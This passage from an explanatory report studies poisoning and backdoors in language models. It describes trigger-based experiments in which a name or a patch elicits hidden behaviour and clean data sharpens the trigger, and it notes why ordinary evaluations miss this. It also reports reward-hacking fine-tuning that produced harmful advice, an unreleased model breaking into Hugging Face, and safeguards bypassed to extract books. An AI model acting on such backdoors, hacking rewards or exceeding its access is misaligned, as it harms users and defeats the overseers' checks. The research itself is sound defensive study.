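but $a$ was not 2 or any other whole number. Both $a$ and $C$ also changed with the size of the model and over the course of training. A smooth theory allows only whole-number powers, so at least one of its conditions must fail in real training.

One possibility is that the model is not at the bottom of the valley. Training usually stops before it reaches an optimum, and the best parameters for the training text are not exactly the best for new text. On a slope, a short step changes the height in proportion to the step's length, so the damage grows as $e$ instead of $e^2$. Halder and colleagues expect an exponent near 1 early in training for a similar reason. But 1 is a whole number, so something else must produce the fractional exponents.

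They argue that this happens because the data are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare, extreme examples account for much of the total, as a few large fortunes account for much of a country's wealth. They study a simplified regression with a cap, $\tau$, on how much any one example can count. Lowering the cap limits the influence of each poisoned example but also discards some of the information in the rare clean ones. The best cap balances these two effects, and it rises as poisoned examples become rarer.

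Suppose the chance that a clean example is larger than $t$ falls as $1/t^2$. If there is plenty of clean data about every feature, then, leaving out constants, the cap causes an error of $1/\tau$ and the poison causes an error of $e\tau$. The damage is the square of their sum:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + e\tau\right)^2.$$

This is smallest when $\tau = 1/\sqrt{e}$, where it equals $4e$. The damage now grows linearly with $e$, even though every error is still squared, because the best cap depends on $e$. With heavier or lighter tails, the same calculation gives fractional exponents.

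The result changes when each feature appears in only a handful of examples. Most features then receive no poison at all, but a feature that does receive some has too little clean data to outweigh it. The poisoned share determines how many features are hit, not how badly each one is damaged. The total becomes

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2} + e\tau^2,$$

which is smallest at $\tau = e^{-1/4}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{e}$. The exponent has fallen to 0.5. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents.

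The table applies the three exponents to a poisoned share of one in a million, with $C$ set to 1 for illustration. The real constant would differ between models and kinds of poison.

| Exponent $a$ | Increase in perplexity at $e = 0.000001$ | Effect of cutting the share a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000000001% | Damage falls 10,000-fold |
| 1 | 0.0001% | Damage falls 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | Damage falls 10-fold |

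The first and last results differ by a factor of a billion, and the damage equals the share only when the exponent is 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the damage is a thousand times the share, and one poisoned document does a tenth as much damage as a hundred. Even so, a 0.1% rise would only raise perplexity from 20 to 20.02, which nobody using the model would notice. If the constant is anywhere near 1, this amount of poison has a negligible effect on general quality in all three cases.

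The explanation is less certain for language models. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cap, because a short run learns only what the data strongly determine. A longer run would also adjust weakly determined parameters, which poison influences more. They found signs of the required heavy tail in a 168-million-parameter model, but other assumptions remain untested. They also warn that the exponent they measured may not hold for arbitrarily small shares.

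### Poison that works only when diluted

Clean data weakens the damage under every exponent in the table. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it does the opposite.

They began with two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They told one, the teacher, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words, and fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on 5,000 of these exchanges. Alex Cloud and colleagues had already shown that a student can pick up a teacher's habits from unrelated data like this if both started as the same model, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

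In this case the student never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they came from Michael. The researchers then repeated the training with the same 5,000 exchanges plus 100,000 clean ones, in which the original model had continued lists for users with other names or no name. This lowered the poisoned share from 100% to about 5%, but the new student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still never answered anyone else in German.

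The clean exchanges also produced no German on their own. Each set of data had no effect without the other and added 72 percentage points with it, so we can't divide the credit between them according to their shares.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. A larger dataset means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned exchanges alone for as many steps as the full mixture needed. The student never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned exchanges without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time, so too little poison doesn't explain the result either. When they removed the names from all the data, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The German answers also disappeared when general questions and answers replaced all the clean number lists.

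With the dataset fixed at 30,000 exchanges, the German rate was zero when none were poisoned, 59% when 30% were, and zero again when all were. A repeat with freshly generated data gave only 37% at the same mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

### Birds, cheating and handwritten digits

Three more experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In one, Michael asks for the name of a bird and receives one that appeared in Audubon's *Birds of America* in 1838 but is no longer used. In the clean examples, other users ask the same thing and receive names from the book that are still in use. The researchers then asked general questions, on topics such as immigration or new inventions, and a language model judged whether the answers sounded like they came from the nineteenth century. Its judgments were lenient, as only 55% of the 220 positive cases checked by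 a person had a consistent nineteenth-century character.

Another experiment used *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the letter of a grading rule instead of doing the task. One poisoned example asked for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and promised a higher score for a higher proportion of technical words. The reply was just a string of technical words. Each poisoned example also included an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. The experiment tested whether the student would give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

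Here the training set always had 970 examples, so clean examples replaced poisoned ones. With 970 poisoned examples, 6.7% of the student's answers were harmful when the grading instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With a fifth as many poisoned examples (194, plus 776 clean ones), the figure was 15.7%. In one answer, the student told a user there was no need to call anyone about a four-year-old who might have swallowed a button battery.

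The last experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They tested whether the patch would make the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, although no training images of those digits had the patch. The clean data were 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels.

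| Experiment | Trigger present, poison without added clean data | Trigger present, with clean data | Trigger absent, with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century answers | 8.1% | 71.9% | 6.1% or less |
| Harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 0.3% or less |

The digit experiment also shows that adding clean data does not always strengthen a bad input. When the researchers added 9,000 more correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the patch caused only 6.2% of those digits to be misread as 7.

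### How clean data singles out the trigger

Suppose you fell ill every time you ate prawns with mayonnaise. You can't tell from those meals alone which was to blame. If you then eat mayonnaise without prawns and stay well, those prawn-free meals give you good reason to suspect the prawns.

The poisoned exchanges present the same difficulty because Michael's name and a request to continue a list always appear together, so either could explain the German influence. The clean exchanges contain the request without the name and show no German influence, which leaves the name as the remaining explanation.

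A small regression shows this in numbers. Let $u$ be 1 when an example contains the task and $v$ be 1 when it contains the trigger, and otherwise let them be 0. Let $y$ be 1 when the example shows the trait. We predict $y$ as $w_u u + w_v v$ and choose the two weights by *ridge regression*, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared weights:

$$\sum (y - w_u u - w_v v)^2 + w_u^2 + w_v^2.$$

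With only the 100 poisoned rows, where $u$, $v$ and $y$ are all 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. For example, $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is half of $1^2 + 0^2$. The penalty also shrinks both weights slightly, to $100/201$, or about 0.50 each.

Now add 1,000 clean rows in which $u$ is 1 but $v$ and $y$ are 0. Any weight on the task now causes an error in a thousand rows. The best weights satisfy

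$$1101\,w_u + 100\,w_v = 100, \qquad 100\,w_u + 101\,w_v = 100,$$

which gives $w_u \approx 0.001$ and $w_v \approx 0.99$. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the predicted strength of the trait is simply $w_v$.

| Clean rows | Poisoned share of rows | Weight on the task | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.66 |
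| 10 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The first ten clean rows cause most of the change in the two weights. The sum of the weights, which is the prediction for a poisoned row, hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom. Someone who checked only how well the regression fitted the poisoned rows would therefore miss the change.

The model that Clarke and colleagues use is also a ridge regression, but its task feature is much stronger than its trigger feature. The whole request and reply reflect the task, while the trigger is only a name. A strong feature needs only a small weight to explain the trait, so the penalty favours the task and leaves the trigger with almost nothing. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task, the fraction of the trait that a question from Michael brings out is

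$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + n_c}},$$

where $a$ is small if the task feature is strong and $c$ is large if the trigger feature is weak. The regression in the table has $a = c = 1$. Clarke and colleagues illustrate theirs with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. On those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone bring out 3% of the trait, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises this to 76%. A million poisoned examples with no clean ones would still give only 3%. This looks much more like the German experiment than a rise from 0.50 to 0.99 does, although the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

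### The minimum amount of poison

No amount of clean data removes the term $c/n_p$ from the formula, so with 500 poisoned examples and $c = 1{,}500$, at most a quarter of the trait can appear.

The experiments also showed that it took a minimum number of poisoned exchanges to make the student answer in German. With 100,000 clean exchanges, 400 poisoned ones produced no German answers, 500 produced 18%, and 1,500 produced 70%. The minimum seems to depend on how often poisoned exchanges appear during training. Each batch held 128 exchanges, so with 500 poisoned ones most batches would contain one or none.

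Beyond that point, more clean data weakens the effect again. In two runs with 500 poisoned and 25,000 clean exchanges, the German rate peaked at 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean exchanges, it peaked at 0% and 2%. But 1,500 poisoned exchanges still worked with as many as 400,000 clean ones, with peaks between 42% and 62%.

The regression has no batches, so it can't reproduce this decline. It also wrongly predicts that poisoned data alone will never teach a model the German habit. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned it from 50,000 or more poisoned exchanges with no clean data.

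These results come from small models, and all except the digit network's come from fine-tuning on data the researchers constructed. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. In the experiments where about 250 documents created a backdoor, extra clean text made little difference, perhaps because a pretraining set already contains all the contrast a model needs.

### Clean data that contains the trigger

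None of the clean data discussed so far contained the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when clean answers appear alongside the trigger.

The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on answers that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French written entirely in capitals, or harmful financial advice that used the proper technical terms. Most of these answers followed an instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, and the instruction came to trigger that trait. The researchers then replaced up to half of the answers under that instruction with clean ones. Averaged over six experiments, the unwanted trait weakened roughly in proportion as the share of bad answers fell.

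So the share of bad examples does predict the effect if we count only examples that contain the trigger, as with the spam filter and the word "meeting". Clean examples without the trigger don't change this share, but they can teach a model to show the behaviour only when the trigger is present. Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately used this effect by pairing a small set of clean answers with varied ordinary instructions, which made the unwanted trait much rarer when nobody had asked for it.

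### Average quality and behaviour after a rare cue

In the digit experiment, before the researchers added clean images, the network misread 83.5% of ordinary, unpatched images of 0 to 4 as 7, which anybody testing it would have noticed. The clean images removed that error, but they also made the patch about six times as likely to make the network misread a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. An ordinary test would not reveal this because ordinary images have no patch.

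An average over many prompts gives each kind of prompt a weight equal to how common it is. If a trigger appears in a fraction $f$ of prompts, the change in the average failure rate is

$$f \times (\text{change with the trigger}) + (1-f) \times (\text{change without it}).$$

Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in ten million, and a backdoor raises the failure rate on those prompts from 0% to 100% without affecting any others. The average failure rate rises by 0.00001 percentage points. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the trigger.

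The quadratic law and its fractional versions describe only the average effect. The poison that Halder and colleagues used contained a trigger, but they measured their power laws entirely on clean text, so a tiny $\Delta$ doesn't show that the trigger had little effect. With a constant of 1, the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to poison their largest model would raise perplexity on ordinary text by less than three parts in a trillion under the quadratic law, and by about 0.13% with an exponent of 0.5. Those documents could have a negligible effect on the model's general quality and still determine what it wrote after the trigger.

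This also affects how developers should check data before using it. A team that fine-tuned a model on only the 5,000 number lists as a safety test would have found no German and might have approved the lists. To find the backdoor, the team would have had to train a model on the lists together with the rest of the training data, and then happen to ask it a question as Michael.

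## What a model learns from one rare example

The attackers in the poisoning experiments planted many documents to teach a model the same thing. But many examples in an ordinary training set resemble nothing else in the data, such as a photograph of a bird from an odd angle or the only web page about a minor court case. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate model often has to depend on such examples individually, even though each is a tiny share of the total.

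### Training with and without one example

Feldman studies classifiers, which give each input a label, such as "bird" for a photograph. The *memorization* of a training example $x$ is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{right about } x \text{ when trained with } x] - \Pr[\text{right about } x \text{ when trained without } x].$$

These are probabilities because training involves chance, such as random starting values for the parameters. Two runs on the same data can give different answers.

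Suppose a training set contains thousands of photographs of sparrows and one of a kiwi, a round brown bird with no visible wings. Models trained with one particular sparrow photograph label it correctly 99% of the time, and models trained without it do so 98% of the time, so its memorization is the difference, 0.01. Models trained with the kiwi photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so only 10% of the time, so its memorization is 0.85.

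The two photographs make up equal shares of the data, but memorization measures how much adding an example to the data changes the model's answer about that same example. A model can therefore identify the sparrow correctly without having memorized it.

### Why accuracy requires memorizing noise

Feldman's argument starts from the fact that categories contain subgroups of very unequal size. In photographs of birds, for example, a few combinations of species and setting are common and a great many are rare. Statisticians call the rare ones a *long tail*. Similar unevenness produced the fractional exponents in the theory of poisoned data.

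In a dataset of $n$ examples, many rare subgroups appear exactly once. If the learner can't work out the labels of these single examples (*singletons*) from the other data, it must memorize them or get them wrong. Memorizing one is worthwhile if its subgroup makes up about $1/n$ of later cases, because accuracy then rises by about $1/n$. Memorizing an outlier that will hardly ever recur gains almost nothing, but the learner can't tell from a single appearance which kind of example it has.

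Suppose there are 10,000 training photographs. In the world, 1,000 rare subgroups each make up one photograph in 10,000, and 100,000 very rare subgroups each make up one in a million. On average, about 370 of the rare subgroups and 990 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the training data. Memorizing the 370 examples raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while memorizing the 990 raises it by only 0.1. Nearly three-quarters of the memorized examples are therefore almost useless, but a learner that ignored all the examples to avoid the useless ones would lose 3.8 points.

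Feldman proves a general result for a simplified setting in which each subgroup is a single item with one true label. If a learner gets $m$ singletons wrong, its expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least $\tau_1 m$, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. The chance that an item appears exactly once is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the items that do. The label says nothing about how common an item is, so this average is also the expected cost of getting a singleton wrong. In the example with 10,000 photographs, it is about $0.28/n$.

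Feldman also works out a standard long-tailed case, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 items. The second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner gets wrong lowers its accuracy by about $0.47/n$. A learner that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

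The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a photograph is the only one of its kind and most labels are right, the model's best guess is the photograph's given label, even when that label is wrong. But when many similar photographs are labelled correctly, the model can use them to detect the mistake, and memorizing the wrong label can make the model worse.

All this depends on the data having a long tail. If hardly any subgroups have frequencies near $1/n$, a learner can ignore examples that are the only ones from their subgroup and lose almost no accuracy.

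### Thousands of models with different images missing

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on two collections of smaller images, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Each model was trained on a random 70% of the training images, so for any given image, the researchers could compare the models trained on it with the roughly 30% trained without it. Removing one image at a time, and retraining often enough to average out chance, would have taken millions of runs.

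Researchers looked for test images that depended on a memorized training image, meaning that training on that image raised the model's chance of labeling the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Dependent test images | Share of the test set | Dependent on just one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
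| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The researchers then removed every training image that CIFAR-100's dependent test images relied on, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 dependent images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points, nearly all of it from those 888 images.

Some of these pairs are artefacts. Where the influence was above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which should not have been in both the training and test sets. But in more than 80% of the pairs the influence was weaker, and most of these images looked alike without coming from the same series. Single images mattered least in MNIST, as expected for a dataset with little variety and many examples of each digit.

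*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the same comparison to text. It separates common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, from details a model learns from a single document. According to a survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the experiments used 400 models, and the most memorized texts were generally unconventional ones, such as tables, lists and passages in capitals.

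### Measuring memorization without retraining

Nobody can afford to train hundreds of versions of a frontier model, so researchers need a substitute for the model that never saw the example. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes one approach. Its researchers planted made-up secrets, called *canaries*, in the training data. They then checked how highly the trained model ranked each secret among all the alternatives that could have filled its place. If there are $R$ possible secrets and the model ranks the planted one in position $r$, its *exposure* is

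$$\log_2 R - \log_2 r.$$

With about a million possible codes, a planted code ranked first has an exposure of 20, and one ranked halfway down has an exposure of 1. The researchers used this test on Smart Compose, a Google model trained on billions of sequences. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses it, because exposure can reveal that a model gives the planted code a slightly higher probability than other codes, even if the model never outputs it.

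A second approach, *extraction*, tests whether a model can reproduce real training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

Such averages hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely.

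Commercial products have safeguards against reproducing books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 versions of four of these products. In single runs, they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 first. They used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models by risk. Most of their attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered at most a tenth of the text.

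A model can also produce a passage it never saw, if the words are predictable enough. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compared training text with similar text written after a model's training cutoff. Given the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

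A similar comparison for whole books used a later book by the same author as the standard. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*. But memorized text isn't always easy to extract. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

A famous novel is a poor example of a rare document, though, because its text probably appears many times in the training data, in full copies and in quotations. These studies therefore can't show how much a model learns from one copy.

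### Repetition and a larger corpus

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies of an example in the training data, and also increased with model size. Removing duplicates can cut memorization by up to a factor of ten, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

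In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the full training data of several open models to count how many times each passage appeared. Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, continued a passage correctly for 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts if the passage appeared once in the data, and in 48.5% if it appeared ten or more times. Only 26 passages appeared that often, so the 48.5% figure is rough. For the larger OLMo 3 32B, the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%.

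The models reproduced even less when the researchers prompted them with everyday sentences. Less than 1% of those outputs contained 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. With no prompt at all, OLMo 3 produced such a run in 41% of its outputs, but most of the long matches the researchers inspected were coding exercises and other code. So for most documents that appear once, an author can reasonably expect not to be quoted word for word.

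Counting copies in existing data has a weakness, because texts that people copy often may also be easier to learn. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They planted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts between 0 and 256 times in collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each collection. On nearly all their tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger collection, so models memorized a text less well from the same number of copies.

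Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison of two corpus sizes shows that dilution happens, but not that a text's share of the corpus alone determines the result. Another of their experiments suggests that timing also matters. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied only when the planted texts appeared. The finished model had not memorized texts that appeared in the first quarter of training, but when they appeared in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on them throughout.

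This suggests that the model gradually forgets a text while it trains on other material. In the larger corpus, the model trains on five times as much other material between copies on average, so it has more time to forget.

Hubble's results seem to conflict with the finding that about 250 documents can create a backdoor regardless of the size of the training set. One likely reason is that the backdoor's trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents, whereas phrases in a biography, such as "was born in", have millions of other endings in ordinary documents. The tests also differed, since the poisoning researchers mainly checked whether a conspicuous behaviour appeared, while many of Hubble's tests could detect a partial weakening of the effect. Planting both kinds of text in the same corpora would help separate these explanations.

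Even when an example is diluted in a large corpus, its share of the training data is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. Sixteen copies of a 200-token biography make up about 3 tokens in every 100 million of Hubble's smaller corpus. After training on that corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model could still pick a missing personal detail from a list of candidates with nearly 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography.

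A single copy sometimes had an effect too. Models trained on the smaller corpus did better on questions from three benchmarks after seeing those questions once. Verbatim reproduction took more copies. The 8-billion-parameter model assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages at four copies, but began to reproduce them exactly only at sixteen.

### Limiting one record's effect by design

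A developer can also choose a training method that limits what any single record can do. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $O$,

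$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any outcome, and $\delta$ allows a tiny amount beyond that limit. To stay within these limits, developers cap how much each example can change the model's parameters in a training step, then add random noise to hide its remaining influence.

If $\varepsilon$ is 2, one record can multiply a probability by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. Suppose a model that had never seen someone's ten-digit phone number would have a one in 10 billion chance of producing it. Training on one record that contains the number can raise this chance to at most 7.4 in 10 billion, plus $\delta$. The guarantee is weaker for outcomes that were already fairly likely. In the worst case, one record could raise a 12% chance to 88%, although most records will have far less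 effect.

The protection also weakens quickly for groups of records. Changing $k$ records one at a time multiplies the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, so the limit for the whole group is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table leaves out $\delta$, which weakens the guarantee further.

| Records changed | Largest factor when $\varepsilon = 2$ | A one-in-a-million outcome could rise to |
|---|---|---|
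| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 100% |
| 250 | $e^{500}$, about $10^{217}$ | 100% |

No probability can exceed 1, so a limit of $e^{500}$ guarantees nothing. The noise and the caps could still stop an attacker who planted 250 documents, but the guarantee wouldn't rule out success. To give a group of 250 records the limit that one record has here, a developer would need an $\varepsilon$ of $2/250$, or 0.008, for each record. That would normally take much more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn.

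### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google researchers trained from scratch with differential privacy. They used a 13-trillion-token dataset, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most about one in 9 billion. When they gave the model the beginnings of roughly a million training passages, they found no exact or approximate memorization. The model belongs to the Gemma family, and the same test detected some memorization in every version that Google had trained without differential privacy.

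The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. A long document can span several sequences, and the developers included some documents up to seven times, treating each repeat as a separate record. By the group calculation, the guarantee for a short document that appears seven times allows a factor of 1.2 million instead of 7.4.

The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of the same size without the guarantee, and of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

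| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers judge it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of that gap may be due to its use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe rather than to its privacy protections.

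The largest loss was on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma scored less than a third as much as Gemma 3. This fits Feldman's theory, since a model can learn how people behave in everyday situations from many documents, but an obscure fact may appear in only a few. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports lower factual accuracy for VaultGemma, whose average score on three sets of topics was 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points below Gemma 3's.

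Feldman expects methods that limit memorization to lower accuracy unevenly across groups of people, as well as across facts. Accuracy drops most for a group that supplies few examples, because it depends more on the model memorizing each one.

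## Safety rules that measure risk against competitors

The danger from AI depends on all the models that people can use, so any single model is one contributor among many. Several AI companies have written this idea into their *safety frameworks*, the documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards those abilities require. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a company may conclude that its own safeguards no longer achieve much and relax them. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

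### One model, several baselines

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, while *absolute risk* is the total. Suppose an amateur using a new model has an 8.5% chance of making a certain toxin. The model's marginal risk depends on what we assume the amateur would use instead.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 2% | 6.5 points |
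| The best models of 2023 | 3% | 5.5 points |
| The company's own previous model | 6% | 2.5 points |
| A competitor's current model | 8% | 0.5 points |

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an October 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues discuss baselines like these and consider comparison sensible in general. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate their absolute probability with much confidence, but researchers can often tell whether people do better with a model than without it. A model that only repeats what is in every chemistry textbook adds little danger, and a rule that ignored the textbooks would restrict it for almost no benefit.

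Regulators outside AI also use comparisons. A principle in European transport requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones, so the comparison sets a minimum standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may seem to add little risk if several others already work with it, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

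### The competitor clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that lowering its requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could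 reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The conditions about announcing a change and keeping safeguards more protective than the rival's appear only in the section on lowering requirements.

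Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it broadened this exception to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This is the argument from smallness in a company's own rules, although "small" here describes the company's marginal effect on risk and not just its share of it.

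Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes some safeguards as much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them. It also allows weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. This makes some sense for theft, because thieves who want a model with a certain ability can steal it from the least secure developer that has one. Extra security at other developers therefore does little to protect that ability.

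Meta's rule resembles the but-for test that courts use. Its most serious category covers a model only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release models and either one would be enough for an attack, neither model meets the definition. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this in practice.

### The wording at the end of 2026

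Anthropic's old clause no longer appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July. The company rewrote the policy in February, when it also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It now separates what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow those industry recommendations if others don't.

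Anthropic can still partly justify going ahead by pointing to its small marginal risk, even if it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry. In that case, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve.

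The new policy also uses competitors as a reason to be more careful. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that could largely automate AI research, it promises to delay its own as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. But if even one of those competitors lacks them, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it.

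OpenAI's clause appears unchanged since April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. In September it used the existing framework to give its Astra model the highest danger rating for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). At the end of that month it was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

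### Is the rival really less careful?

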